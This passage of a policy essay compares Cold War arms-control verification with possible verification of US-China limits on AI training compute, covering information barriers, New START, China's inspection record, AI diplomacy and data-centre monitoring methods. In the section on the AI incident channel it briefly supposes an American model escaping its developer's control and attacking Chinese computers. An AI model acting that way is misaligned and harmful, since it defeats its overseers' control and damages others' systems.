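Suppose the ratio was sixteen to one and the mass was 3.7 kilograms, above the agreed minimum of two kilograms. The inspector would see three "pass" results but neither the ratio nor the mass. A watchdog circuit would disable the equipment if anyone opened it, and shielding would keep signals from getting in or out.

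This protected the host's secrets, but it made it easier to cheat with the instrument. The host country would build the equipment and certify that it could not leak secrets. The IAEA would have to make sure that nobody had rigged it to pass a container of scrap metal. Inspectors could test it with reference samples, some that should pass and some that should fail, but a hidden switch might still change the result when the real container arrived. In 2001 Shea called this problem, known as authentication, the agency's most challenging task. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) describes a seminar where speakers still listed it as unresolved.

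#### What the inspectors could not have known

The working group considered four levels of verification and chose the second, under which the agency would accept plutonium in secret forms without trying to establish that it came from warheads. To prove that an object was a genuine warhead part, inspectors would have needed a trusted example for comparison, and they would have come closer to learning the warhead's design.

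The group also informally treated a loss of about one per cent of the monitored material as a possible sign of strategic change. In a separate agreement of 2000, each country had promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. One per cent of that is 340 kilograms, enough for more than 40 bombs under the IAEA's usual assumption of eight kilograms each. A loss that size would be a disaster in a country without nuclear weapons, but it would change little between two countries that already had thousands of them.

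By November 2001 Washington and Moscow were close to settling a model agreement, but the new administrations of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin lost interest. In 2002 the parties declared the study a success and closed it. Shea later said that the two administrations had decided to "call it a success, and walk away". Each country was left free to negotiate its own arrangement with the IAEA, but neither did.

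The Trilateral Initiative weakens the claim that secrecy made international inspection of weapons material impossible. But when Shea described the first full system in 2001, it had not yet been built, and neither the host governments nor the IAEA had accepted it for use. The plan also covered only surplus material, so inspectors could not have learned from it how many missiles were ready to fire.

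*Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) observes that fear of leaks has kept governments from using warhead authentication for more than fifty years. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) demonstrates a measuring system with no digital or programmable parts between the detector and the final count, so a rogue program could not be hidden there, though inspectors would still have to check the circuits.

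### Why missile inspection stayed bilateral

By 1991 American and Soviet officers were inspecting each other's missile bases, and both governments were negotiating a chemical weapons treaty that would use international inspectors. They could have asked an international agency to count missiles too.

In *Legal Aspects of Bilateral Arms Control Treaties* (1991), two American officials, Thomas Graham of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and Edward Ifft of the State Department, considered the possibility of inspection teams that included people from other countries. They saw the IAEA's good record as a possible precedent and accepted that exposure by respected outsiders might deter cheating. But they expected the two superpowers to handle verification and compliance entirely by themselves for the foreseeable future.

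#### Control of the verdict

Graham and Ifft called the treaties "self-enforcing", meaning that no court had authority over them. They wrote that third-party mediation appealed to neither side because both wanted to protect their national security and intelligence sources.

This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, because it comes from officials who worked on the treaties. But their reasons apply much better to judging violations than to counting missiles, which requires no secret intelligence. The officials were also American, and by then the Soviet government was publicly calling for UN verification.

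#### Only two parties to satisfy

Two governments can settle awkward details privately. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but even weapon designers cannot predict the size of an explosion exactly. Graham and Ifft recount that some months after signing, the two sides agreed verbally that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations. This vague understanding never caused a problem. Dozens of governments would have found it much harder to agree on, and it would have been much harder to turn into instructions for an inspectorate.

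The inspections also needed constant negotiation. After ratifying the INF Treaty, the two sides spent two years writing a 150-page memorandum on procedures while their inspectors were already at work. The START Treaty and its attachments ran to more than 800 pages. An agency would have had to take part in these talks or wait for them to finish before training its inspectors.

This explains why a bilateral system was convenient, but not why the two governments could not have hired an agency to carry out inspections. The IAEA was the only participant in the Trilateral Initiative besides Washington and Moscow. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, which had long been suspicious of each other's nuclear programmes, created a joint inspectorate and also agreed to admit the IAEA.

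#### Design secrets and third countries

The Trilateral Initiative's problems with Article I show that the danger of spreading warhead designs to other countries was a legal obstacle as well as a practical one. But Graham and Ifft expected START inspections to be mostly counting, and inspectors could count a missile's warheads while covers hid their details. The two officials did not mention proliferation among their reasons for keeping third parties out.

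#### Reciprocity

Bilateral inspection gave the two sides equal access to each other and some extra intelligence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, former Pentagon official Austin Long says that inspections under New START, a successor to the 1991 treaty, helped American intelligence understand Russian forces and benefited the Russians too.

An international inspectorate could also have given both sides equal access, so the extra intelligence is a better reason to prefer the rival's inspectors than equal access alone. Long's remark and Grinevsky's argument to the Politburo show that governments valued this intelligence, but they don't prove that negotiators rejected an international inspectorate to keep it.

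The superpowers' wish to control the verdict explains well why the treaties had no arbiter. The absence of neutral inspectors probably has a simpler explanation. Once each government had agreed to admit the other's officers, neutral inspectors no longer solved a problem for either of them, so neither needed a strong objection to leave them out. The United States had set up its own On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988, and replacing the agency's staff with international officials would have given it less information without making the count much more reliable.

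### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* Today neither country has a treaty right to inspect the other's strategic forces, and no international body has one either.

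In practice the inspections had ended long before. The two sides paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Russia refused to restart them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped supplying data, and the United States then did the same. "We just basically get nothing now," an analyst told The Washington Times (2026) the day before the treaty expired.

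An account from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, explains the suspension by a concern similar to Khrushchev's. The treaty required Russia to report where its heavy bombers were while Ukraine was attacking their bases, apparently with the help of American intelligence. The council calls this the final straw. Russia had other reasons to put pressure on Washington, but the military danger was plausible. A neutral body could in principle have kept the bombers' locations to itself and reported only the totals. The bilateral system offered no such protection because the reports went to the United States, which was also arming Ukraine.

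National technical means are now the main source of information. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the State Department used them to judge that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might briefly have exceeded it. But the treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites has lapsed too. The federation thinks it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory any time soon. It suggests an agreement that uses national or commercial satellites to count launchers and bombers.

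The United States, Russia and China disagree about which weapons to limit and who should take part. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Washington wants future arms control to address all Russian nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, and has proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability. But President Trump said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone.

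Before the treaty expired, Moscow offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification, but Washington never formally replied. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals. By late September, the Kremlin was complaining that talks on a replacement were overdue, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

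China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said in February that his country would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage" because the United States and Russia had to reduce their much larger arsenals first. On 19 November, Presidents Xi Jinping, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat the demand for deep American and Russian cuts in his statement for the meeting, although he did not withdraw it. The presidents set no timetable, and Putin said their declaration would not force anyone to comply, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

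Experts from all three countries have served on UN groups that studied how to verify nuclear disarmament, and agreed to reports on general principles in 2019 and 2023. In 2026, their governments made statements about limits and participants, but none proposed an international inspectorate or said who would check any limit they agreed on.

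## China's record on inspection and both governments' positions on AI oversight

China's first objection to arms control was about who made the rules. Until 1971 the Nationalist government in Taiwan held China's seat at the United Nations. The test-ban network that American, British and Soviet negotiators planned from 1958 needed control posts on Chinese soil, but nobody invited the communist government in Beijing to the talks. In January 1960 China's legislature resolved that no disarmament agreement would bind the country unless its own representatives had taken part and signed.

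China would also have seen any UN inspectorate as hostile. Chinese troops had fought an army under the UN flag in Korea, and in 1951 the General Assembly had condemned China as an aggressor. Taiwan held China's place in both the UN and the IAEA. Mao Zedong's government therefore lacked even the Security Council veto that Khrushchev had when he quarrelled with Hammarskjöld.

Beijing denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a "big fraud" that preserved the nuclear monopoly of three countries, and in October 1964 it tested its own bomb. It attacked the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds. China's rejection of both treaties is weak evidence of what it thought about inspectors, because the test-ban treaty had none and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have exempted China from inspection as a nuclear power.

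### How China came to accept inspectors

China joined the IAEA in 1984, when it wanted to buy foreign reactors and the sellers wanted assurances. The next year it offered to open some civilian nuclear sites to safeguards, and the agreement took effect in 1989. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring into force an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information than ordinary safeguards do. China's version mainly covers its nuclear dealings with countries without nuclear weapons. These steps exposed nothing that China wanted to hide, and the American and Soviet voluntary offers were limited in the same way.

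The Chemical Weapons Convention required more of China because it covered weapons that China might have had. Chinese negotiators were among the more reluctant to accept challenge inspections. When China signed in January 1993, it warned other members not to use inspections to pry into security matters unrelated to chemical weapons. It ratified in 1997, declared former production plants and has since received hundreds of inspections. China also had a particular reason to join, because the Japanese army had left large numbers of chemical shells there in 1945 and the convention obliges Japan to destroy them under international inspection.

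A dispute in the summer of 1993 hardened Chinese suspicion of American intelligence. The American government said it knew that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks before it docked in Saudi Arabia, where Saudi and Chinese officials, advised by American experts, searched the cargo and found none of the chemicals. The American government declined to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on several sources.

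Chinese officials took this as proof that a powerful country could make a false accusation without facing consequences. But the search also cleared China with its accusers present. If Beijing had refused it, many governments would have gone on believing the Americans. The episode is therefore a reason not to trust one country's secret evidence, and a fairly good reason to let someone else inspect.

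China has also accepted inspections by its neighbours' officers. In 1997 it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit the forces within 100 kilometres of their common borders and to inspect one another's compliance. China and the Soviet Union had fought along that frontier in 1969. Like China's other inspection arrangements, the agreement left out strategic nuclear forces, but it shows that Beijing has no fixed objection to a former enemy inspecting its conventional forces.

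### The test-ban talks and other countries' satellites

In the test-ban negotiations of 1994 to 1996, China had to decide what an international body should be allowed to do at a Chinese nuclear site. Its delegation, led by Sha Zukang, fought hardest over what evidence could justify an inspection. China wanted inspection requests to rest on the treaty's international sensor network, while the United States wanted governments to be able to use their own national technical means as well.

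The Chinese argued that giving weight to evidence from advanced satellites and other sensors would favour the few countries that had them. Those countries could choose whom to accuse, they said, while the rest could neither answer accusations nor make their own. The Chinese also proposed adding satellites and detectors of electromagnetic pulses to the international network, which would have given the treaty organisation some of what the Americans already had. Other delegations thought this too expensive.

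The superpowers had taken the opposite view in 1978, when neither would support a UN satellite agency that might weaken their control of the information. China had no such control in the 1990s. A country with poor satellites gains from neutral sensors because, without them, its rival can watch it more closely than it can watch the rival. China now has one of the world's largest fleets of observation satellites, so the argument is much weaker as a complaint about its own position.

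China objected to inequality in satellites, but it also feared spying. When it signed the treaty in September 1996, it declared that it opposed any abuse of verification, including the use of "espionage or human intelligence" to infringe its sovereignty. It preferred neutral instruments to a rival's but was much less willing to accept neutral inspectors. It wanted inspections to be rare and asked for a two-thirds majority to approve each one. If unequal satellites had been its only concern, it might have welcomed frequent inspections by international staff to make up for the satellites it lacked.

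As a compromise, the treaty lets a government cite information from its national technical means when it requests an inspection, provided it obtained the information in accordance with international law. In return, the Americans stopped seeking a simple majority for approving inspections, and the two governments agreed to require 30 of 51 votes. China has not ratified the treaty, but Chinese institutions run monitoring stations for the international network, and the first of these stations was certified in 2016.

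In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China denied it, and the head of the test-ban organisation said that its network had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear test explosion. The network could miss a very small explosion, so the lack of a detection did not disprove the charge. Inspectors might have found something at the site, but none can be sent because the test-ban treaty is not in force. The Americans had made their own judgment from evidence that others could not fully examine, which was what Sha's delegation had objected to.

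### Why China stays out of nuclear limits

China's official reason for refusing to join American and Russian limits is that both countries have much larger arsenals. Independent analysts estimated that China had about 600 warheads at the start of 2025, while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000, including retired ones. Chinese officials add that China keeps its forces at the minimum it needs and has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

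In June 2020 the Trump administration invited China to talks with Russia in Vienna. China sent no one, and the American delegation photographed Chinese flags in front of the empty chairs. The following month Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would be happy to join if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level, which he knew it would not do. His offer resembles those that each superpower used to make expecting a refusal.

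Beijing has also used arms control talks as leverage in other disputes. It discussed nuclear risks with American officials in November 2023, then suspended the talks in July 2024 because Washington was selling weapons to Taiwan.

The small size of China's arsenal is a good reason to refuse a freeze, which would leave China permanently behind, but a weaker reason to refuse a common ceiling. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. China could have accepted that limit without dismantling anything, and could even have kept building, though Washington would not have welcomed a treaty that permitted a Chinese build-up. For China, the main drawback of an equal ceiling would have been having to declare its forces and let foreigners check them. This suggests that secrecy matters more to Beijing than its public statements about numbers imply.

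A small nuclear force depends more on secrecy than a large one. Suppose an attacker can destroy nine in ten of the missiles whose positions it knows. A country with 1,000 missiles in known positions would have 100 left to retaliate with. A country with 100 would have ten, and missile defences might stop most of those. If the smaller country hid half its missiles, it would keep those 50 and about five of the others, compared with 20 if it doubled its force without hiding any.

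Chinese strategists have long treated uncertainty about the size and location of China's missile force as part of its deterrent. Even inspectors who only counted missiles, without publishing their positions, would reduce that uncertainty. They would have to know where to go, and an attacker could use a declared total to work out how many missiles it still had to find.

Khrushchev had much the same fear when the Soviet Union was well behind the United States, and Moscow put off strategic arms talks until it had nearly caught up. If China does the same, its interest in talks should grow with its arsenal, though its government has never said it wants to match the United States and Russia.

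An honest count would have shown that Khrushchev's arsenal was smaller than he boasted. China's leaders, however, have usually said that their force is small and kept the details secret. A count would embarrass them if it showed the force growing faster than a "minimum" deterrent seems to require. In 2021, American researchers studying commercial satellite images found roughly 300 new missile silos in the Chinese desert that Beijing had not announced.

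China also offers a substitute for inspection that Moscow did not offer in 1961. Its officials say that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers, and they point to China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Inspectors cannot verify this promise, and repeating it gives American planners who doubt it no new evidence. Keeping it does limit the forces China can build, because forces built only to retaliate look different from forces built to attack first. But some of China's new silos and early-warning systems have made outsiders less sure which kind it is building.

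The Soviet Union's main secrets were military, and its economy was largely cut off from the American one. China, by contrast, has spent forty years letting foreign engineers, auditors and safeguards inspectors into parts of its industry. It is most secretive about the forces that would have to survive an American attack.

### What each government has said about an international AI body

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council, in language reminiscent of Gromyko's, that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The General Assembly had just created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI, neither of which can inspect or forbid anything. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay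 voted against them.

The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. The offer was striking because the United States had rejected the inspection protocol for that convention in 2001. Trump did not explain what information the system would examine, who would run it, or who would decide that a country had cheated.

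The two speeches were consistent, because Trump wanted to use AI to check a ban on biological weapons, while Kratsios did not want foreigners to regulate AI. Trump kept to the American position when he went to China. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI but conceded that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management.

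China has called for an international body to govern AI since October 2023, when it said it supported discussions within the UN about one. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and officials suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. They said it would promote joint research, help poorer countries use AI, and bring national strategies, rules and technical standards closer together. They did not propose giving it the power to enter data centres, demand companies' records or rule on whether a country had broken an agreement.

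China had founded the organisation by September 2026, according to a foreign reporter's question recorded by Sputnik's Chinese service. It was proposed in 2025 as a body for cooperation and standards. Washington would also have trouble believing that an organisation founded by China and based in Shanghai did not answer to China alone, however fair its staff.

China's call for international control of AI and the United States' defense of its sovereignty only partly resemble the positions that Washington and Moscow, respectively, took in 1946. The international authority Baruch proposed would have owned American bomb plants, so the United States would have given up a great deal under his plan. China's AI proposals would not require Chinese laboratories to admit inspectors, even if Washington accepted all of them.

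### The dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official AI talks then stopped for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), by a Tsinghua University scholar, finds the gap remarkable given how many incidents the most advanced systems had caused in the meantime.

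Trump and Xi agreed to resume intergovernmental talks on AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said that the two leading AI powers needed to promote the technology and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry announced that the first session took place in the United States in September, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

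In 2024 the American side came from the White House and the State Department. In 2026 the chief American spokesman on the subject was the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was also negotiating tariffs. Officials who handle trade can easily link AI safety to other things their governments want, such as access to advanced chips. Brookings lists chip export controls and Chinese access to American models among the questions the dialogue still had to sort out, along with who should attend.

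#### The Washington summit

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's official list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers AI in its seventh item. The governments agreed to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents.

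The American version is almost the same. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the Chinese text beside the relevant passage of The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". He uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so the name does not limit the talks to machines cleverer than people. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

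According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent's idea for the incident channel was to let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz points out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a report would contain. Public statements also did not settle who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

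Under such an arrangement, each government reports on itself. If an American model escaped its developer's control and began attacking Chinese computers, a quick call from Washington might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. But the channel works only if the country with the problem knows about it and chooses to call, and an embarrassed government might wait.

Reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the apparent concession to American preferences. One, in a question recorded by Sputnik, said that China had favoured a broad multilateral approach, whereas this was a narrow warning system between two countries, and asked whether Beijing was changing its position. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not address the contrast. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he said that the UN should be the main channel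 for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States. So far, China has been able to pursue both the UN process and talks with Washington.

#### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said that, besides the incident channel, he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to discussing how to check AI systems. They would exchange methods, but each country would still test its own models and would not have to share the results with the other. According to the same article, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

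Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article mentions neither an agreement on AI nor a session of the dialogue, although both governments had promised an exchange by the end of the month.

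Bessent gave a stronger account the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he described the rule as covering "major" military actions and operations. That wording might not cover a drone choosing a single target, as the first would. Udinmwen, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Until Beijing publishes its own version, it is safer to treat Bessent's account as an American description of a conversation. The narrower 2024 promise about nuclear weapons had a firmer basis, since both governments announced it.

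Neither the September texts on AI nor Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions inspection, verification or a third party. There was no limit on AI to verify, so the omission does not prove that either government has considered and rejected an inspectorate. The American statements at the UN are better evidence of rejection, though Kratsios objected to global governance in general and did not discuss a body that would only verify an agreement between two countries.

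The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued on the same day does not mention AI. But its third paragraph, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), emphasises "the principle of state consent" and warns the International Criminal Court and "other similar bodies" not to abuse their jurisdiction. The warning concerns courts that might prosecute officials, not inspectors who would count missiles or computer chips. Still, three governments that agree on little else declared that outsiders should not judge them without their consent.

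Meanwhile, the United States was relying on measures that did not need China's consent. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers could rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. He expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs still to settle.

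## Whether the Cold War objections apply to AI

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to let anyone on their territory train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, and an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Neither government has proposed such a limit, but it is a useful test case because it caps a quantity, as the missile treaties did. Regulators already use the same figure. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but governments often learn of these only after a model exists, so they use computing power as a stand-in.

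Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million H100 chip-hours, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days. Newer chips would need less time.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Wagman (2026) adds in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that each side must be confident the other is also constrained. Someone therefore has to verify compliance, which raises the Cold War objections to third-party inspectorates again.

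### What an inspector in a data centre could learn

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and needs only enough chips to run it. By contrast, a Soviet inspector in 1988 could not have carried an American missile home, and even with its complete blueprints, his government would still have had to build the factory.

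An inspector could check the size of a training run by counting chips and reading power meters, without handling the weights or logging in to anything. The danger comes from inspectors or monitoring devices that connect to the machines, because a spy would also want to install a device that reads traffic between chips. Some Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, so they would lose less from a leak than the American companies that keep theirs secret.

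Training methods are harder to protect, because an engineer can remember an idea and leave with it. Even the amount of computing used to train a model, which the treaty limits, is usually kept secret by AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the American company Anthropic. An honest count of Khrushchev's missiles would have exposed a weakness, whereas an honest figure for a leading AI model might expose a strength, because competitors could infer that someone has found a way to get the same results with less computing.

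Military secrets are at risk too. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) examines almost the same hypothetical treaty and lists what a monitor might learn incidentally: how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work. One cluster of chips may serve customers in the morning and an intelligence agency at night. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer or a weapon. Daley places AI data centres between the two because they are large industrial sites, like silos, but the same machines can do both permitted and forbidden work.

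The main Soviet fear, that inspectors would find targets for bombers, is a weaker objection to inspecting AI, because large data centres are hard to hide and, unlike the Soviet army's SS-20 missiles, stay in one place. Refusing inspectors may also do little to protect secrets that a rival can already steal. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, so none could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a foreign intelligence service, though companies have had two years to improve since then.

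### A check meant to reveal only compliance

Engineers have proposed ways to verify limits on AI without showing anyone the work being done. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the task into confirming that declarations of chip use are true and the uses allowed, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that no hidden data centres exist. They describe six "layers" of verification and argue that each, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself.

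| Layer | How it would help check the limit | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Needs new analysis methods and probably new devices |
| Analog sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and secure computers test the declarations | Needs sensors, sealed enclosures and trusted computers |
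| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report hidden runs | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers reveal hidden runs | Has precedents, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepts reveal hidden runs | Exists, but third parties can't easily check it |

The analog sensors are the closest equivalent to the scanner at the Soviet missile factory, because they take physical measurements from outside. The method would apply to the 10²⁶ limit roughly as follows.

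1. The data centre's operator declares what its chips have been doing. It keeps the programs, data and periodic snapshots of each model in its own storage, and hands over only a digital fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, but it would no longer match if the operator altered the file.
2. Meters on the power supply, and perhaps other sensors, record how hard the chips are working. From these readings the inspectors estimate the total amount of computing.
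3. The inspectors choose short stretches of the declared work at random. A small cluster of computers, which both governments have examined and guard together, repeats each stretch from one snapshot to the next. It reports only whether the result matches.
4. The inspectors subtract the confirmed work from the total. If what remains is too small to contain a forbidden run, the site passes.

Because the stretches are chosen at random, the third step takes little computation. If an operator has falsified one stretch in a hundred and the cluster repeats 300 stretches, the chance of catching at least one false stretch is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

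The subtraction is more sensitive to error. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of their work. Over a year, the unaccounted 5 per cent comes to about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. One such site could not hide a run of 10²⁶ operations, but two working together could. If the treaty set the limit at 10²⁵, a single site could hide six forbidden runs. A lower limit therefore requires better meters or more intrusive checks.

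Power meters and digital fingerprints exist, but nobody has built the jointly guarded clusters. Baker and colleagues list sealed server enclosures, tests for faked work and better estimates of power use as unfinished research. Until that research makes substantial progress, they expect that states could get around the technical layers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call a computing site that both sides trust "a tall order". The builders of the information barrier for plutonium met the same difficulty.

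Estimates of the delay differ. Scher and Thiergart thought most methods needed years of development. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost at once. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend on people walking through data centres, the kind of inspection the two governments have most reason to resist.

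One simpler idea resembles the SALT II rule that similar weapons must look different from outside. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer customers' questions, which takes little communication outside the group, but they could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables occasionally but would not need to see any code.

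Some writers expect verification to rely mostly on mathematical proofs. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without showing the data. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a Tsinghua University commentary, Dong makes a similar case from the Chinese side and wants outside parties to run tests that others can repeat. Daley accepts that such proofs can limit what a single exchange reveals, but worries that a long series of yes-or-no answers, combined with satellite pictures, power bills and job advertisements, might show when a laboratory runs its experiments and how reliable its machines are. The inspected country also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems could extract from records stored today.

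Daley is right that no protocol can prevent this leakage, but a country exposes some of the same information by building data centres, hiring staff and releasing models. A well-designed yes-or-no check would probably reveal little beyond that, while inspectors with cameras, the option available to the two governments now, would reveal much more.

### What outsiders can see

Satellites made SALT I possible by counting silos and submarines. They can also find a large AI data centre from its size, cooling equipment and power lines, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering users' questions. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers of verification.

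If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, the 29,000 chips in the 100-day run would draw about 40 megawatts. This is 4 per cent of the capacity of a one-gigawatt campus. Photographs of the campus would therefore show only that its owner could break the treaty, which everyone would already know.

In December 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided an unusual test of outside estimates of the computing used in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that these included some of the models that had advanced the state of the art, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing involved.

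Under the imaginary treaty, a foreign analyst who relied on those estimates might have reported American violations that had not happened. Anthropic could have cleared itself only by opening its records, and a suspicious government would have wanted to check those too. An intelligence agency may know more than public analysts because it can intercept messages, recruit employees and break into networks. But its evidence would be secret, so the accused government could dismiss it.

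McCandlish's statement also weakens the case for the limit itself. He said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for regulating large developers. A 100-day run of that size would need about 2,900 H100s drawing four megawatts, which would be much harder to spot from above than a gigawatt campus. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news very bad for agreements that depend on tracking computing power, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be dangerous. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so the largest may well have exceeded 10²⁶.

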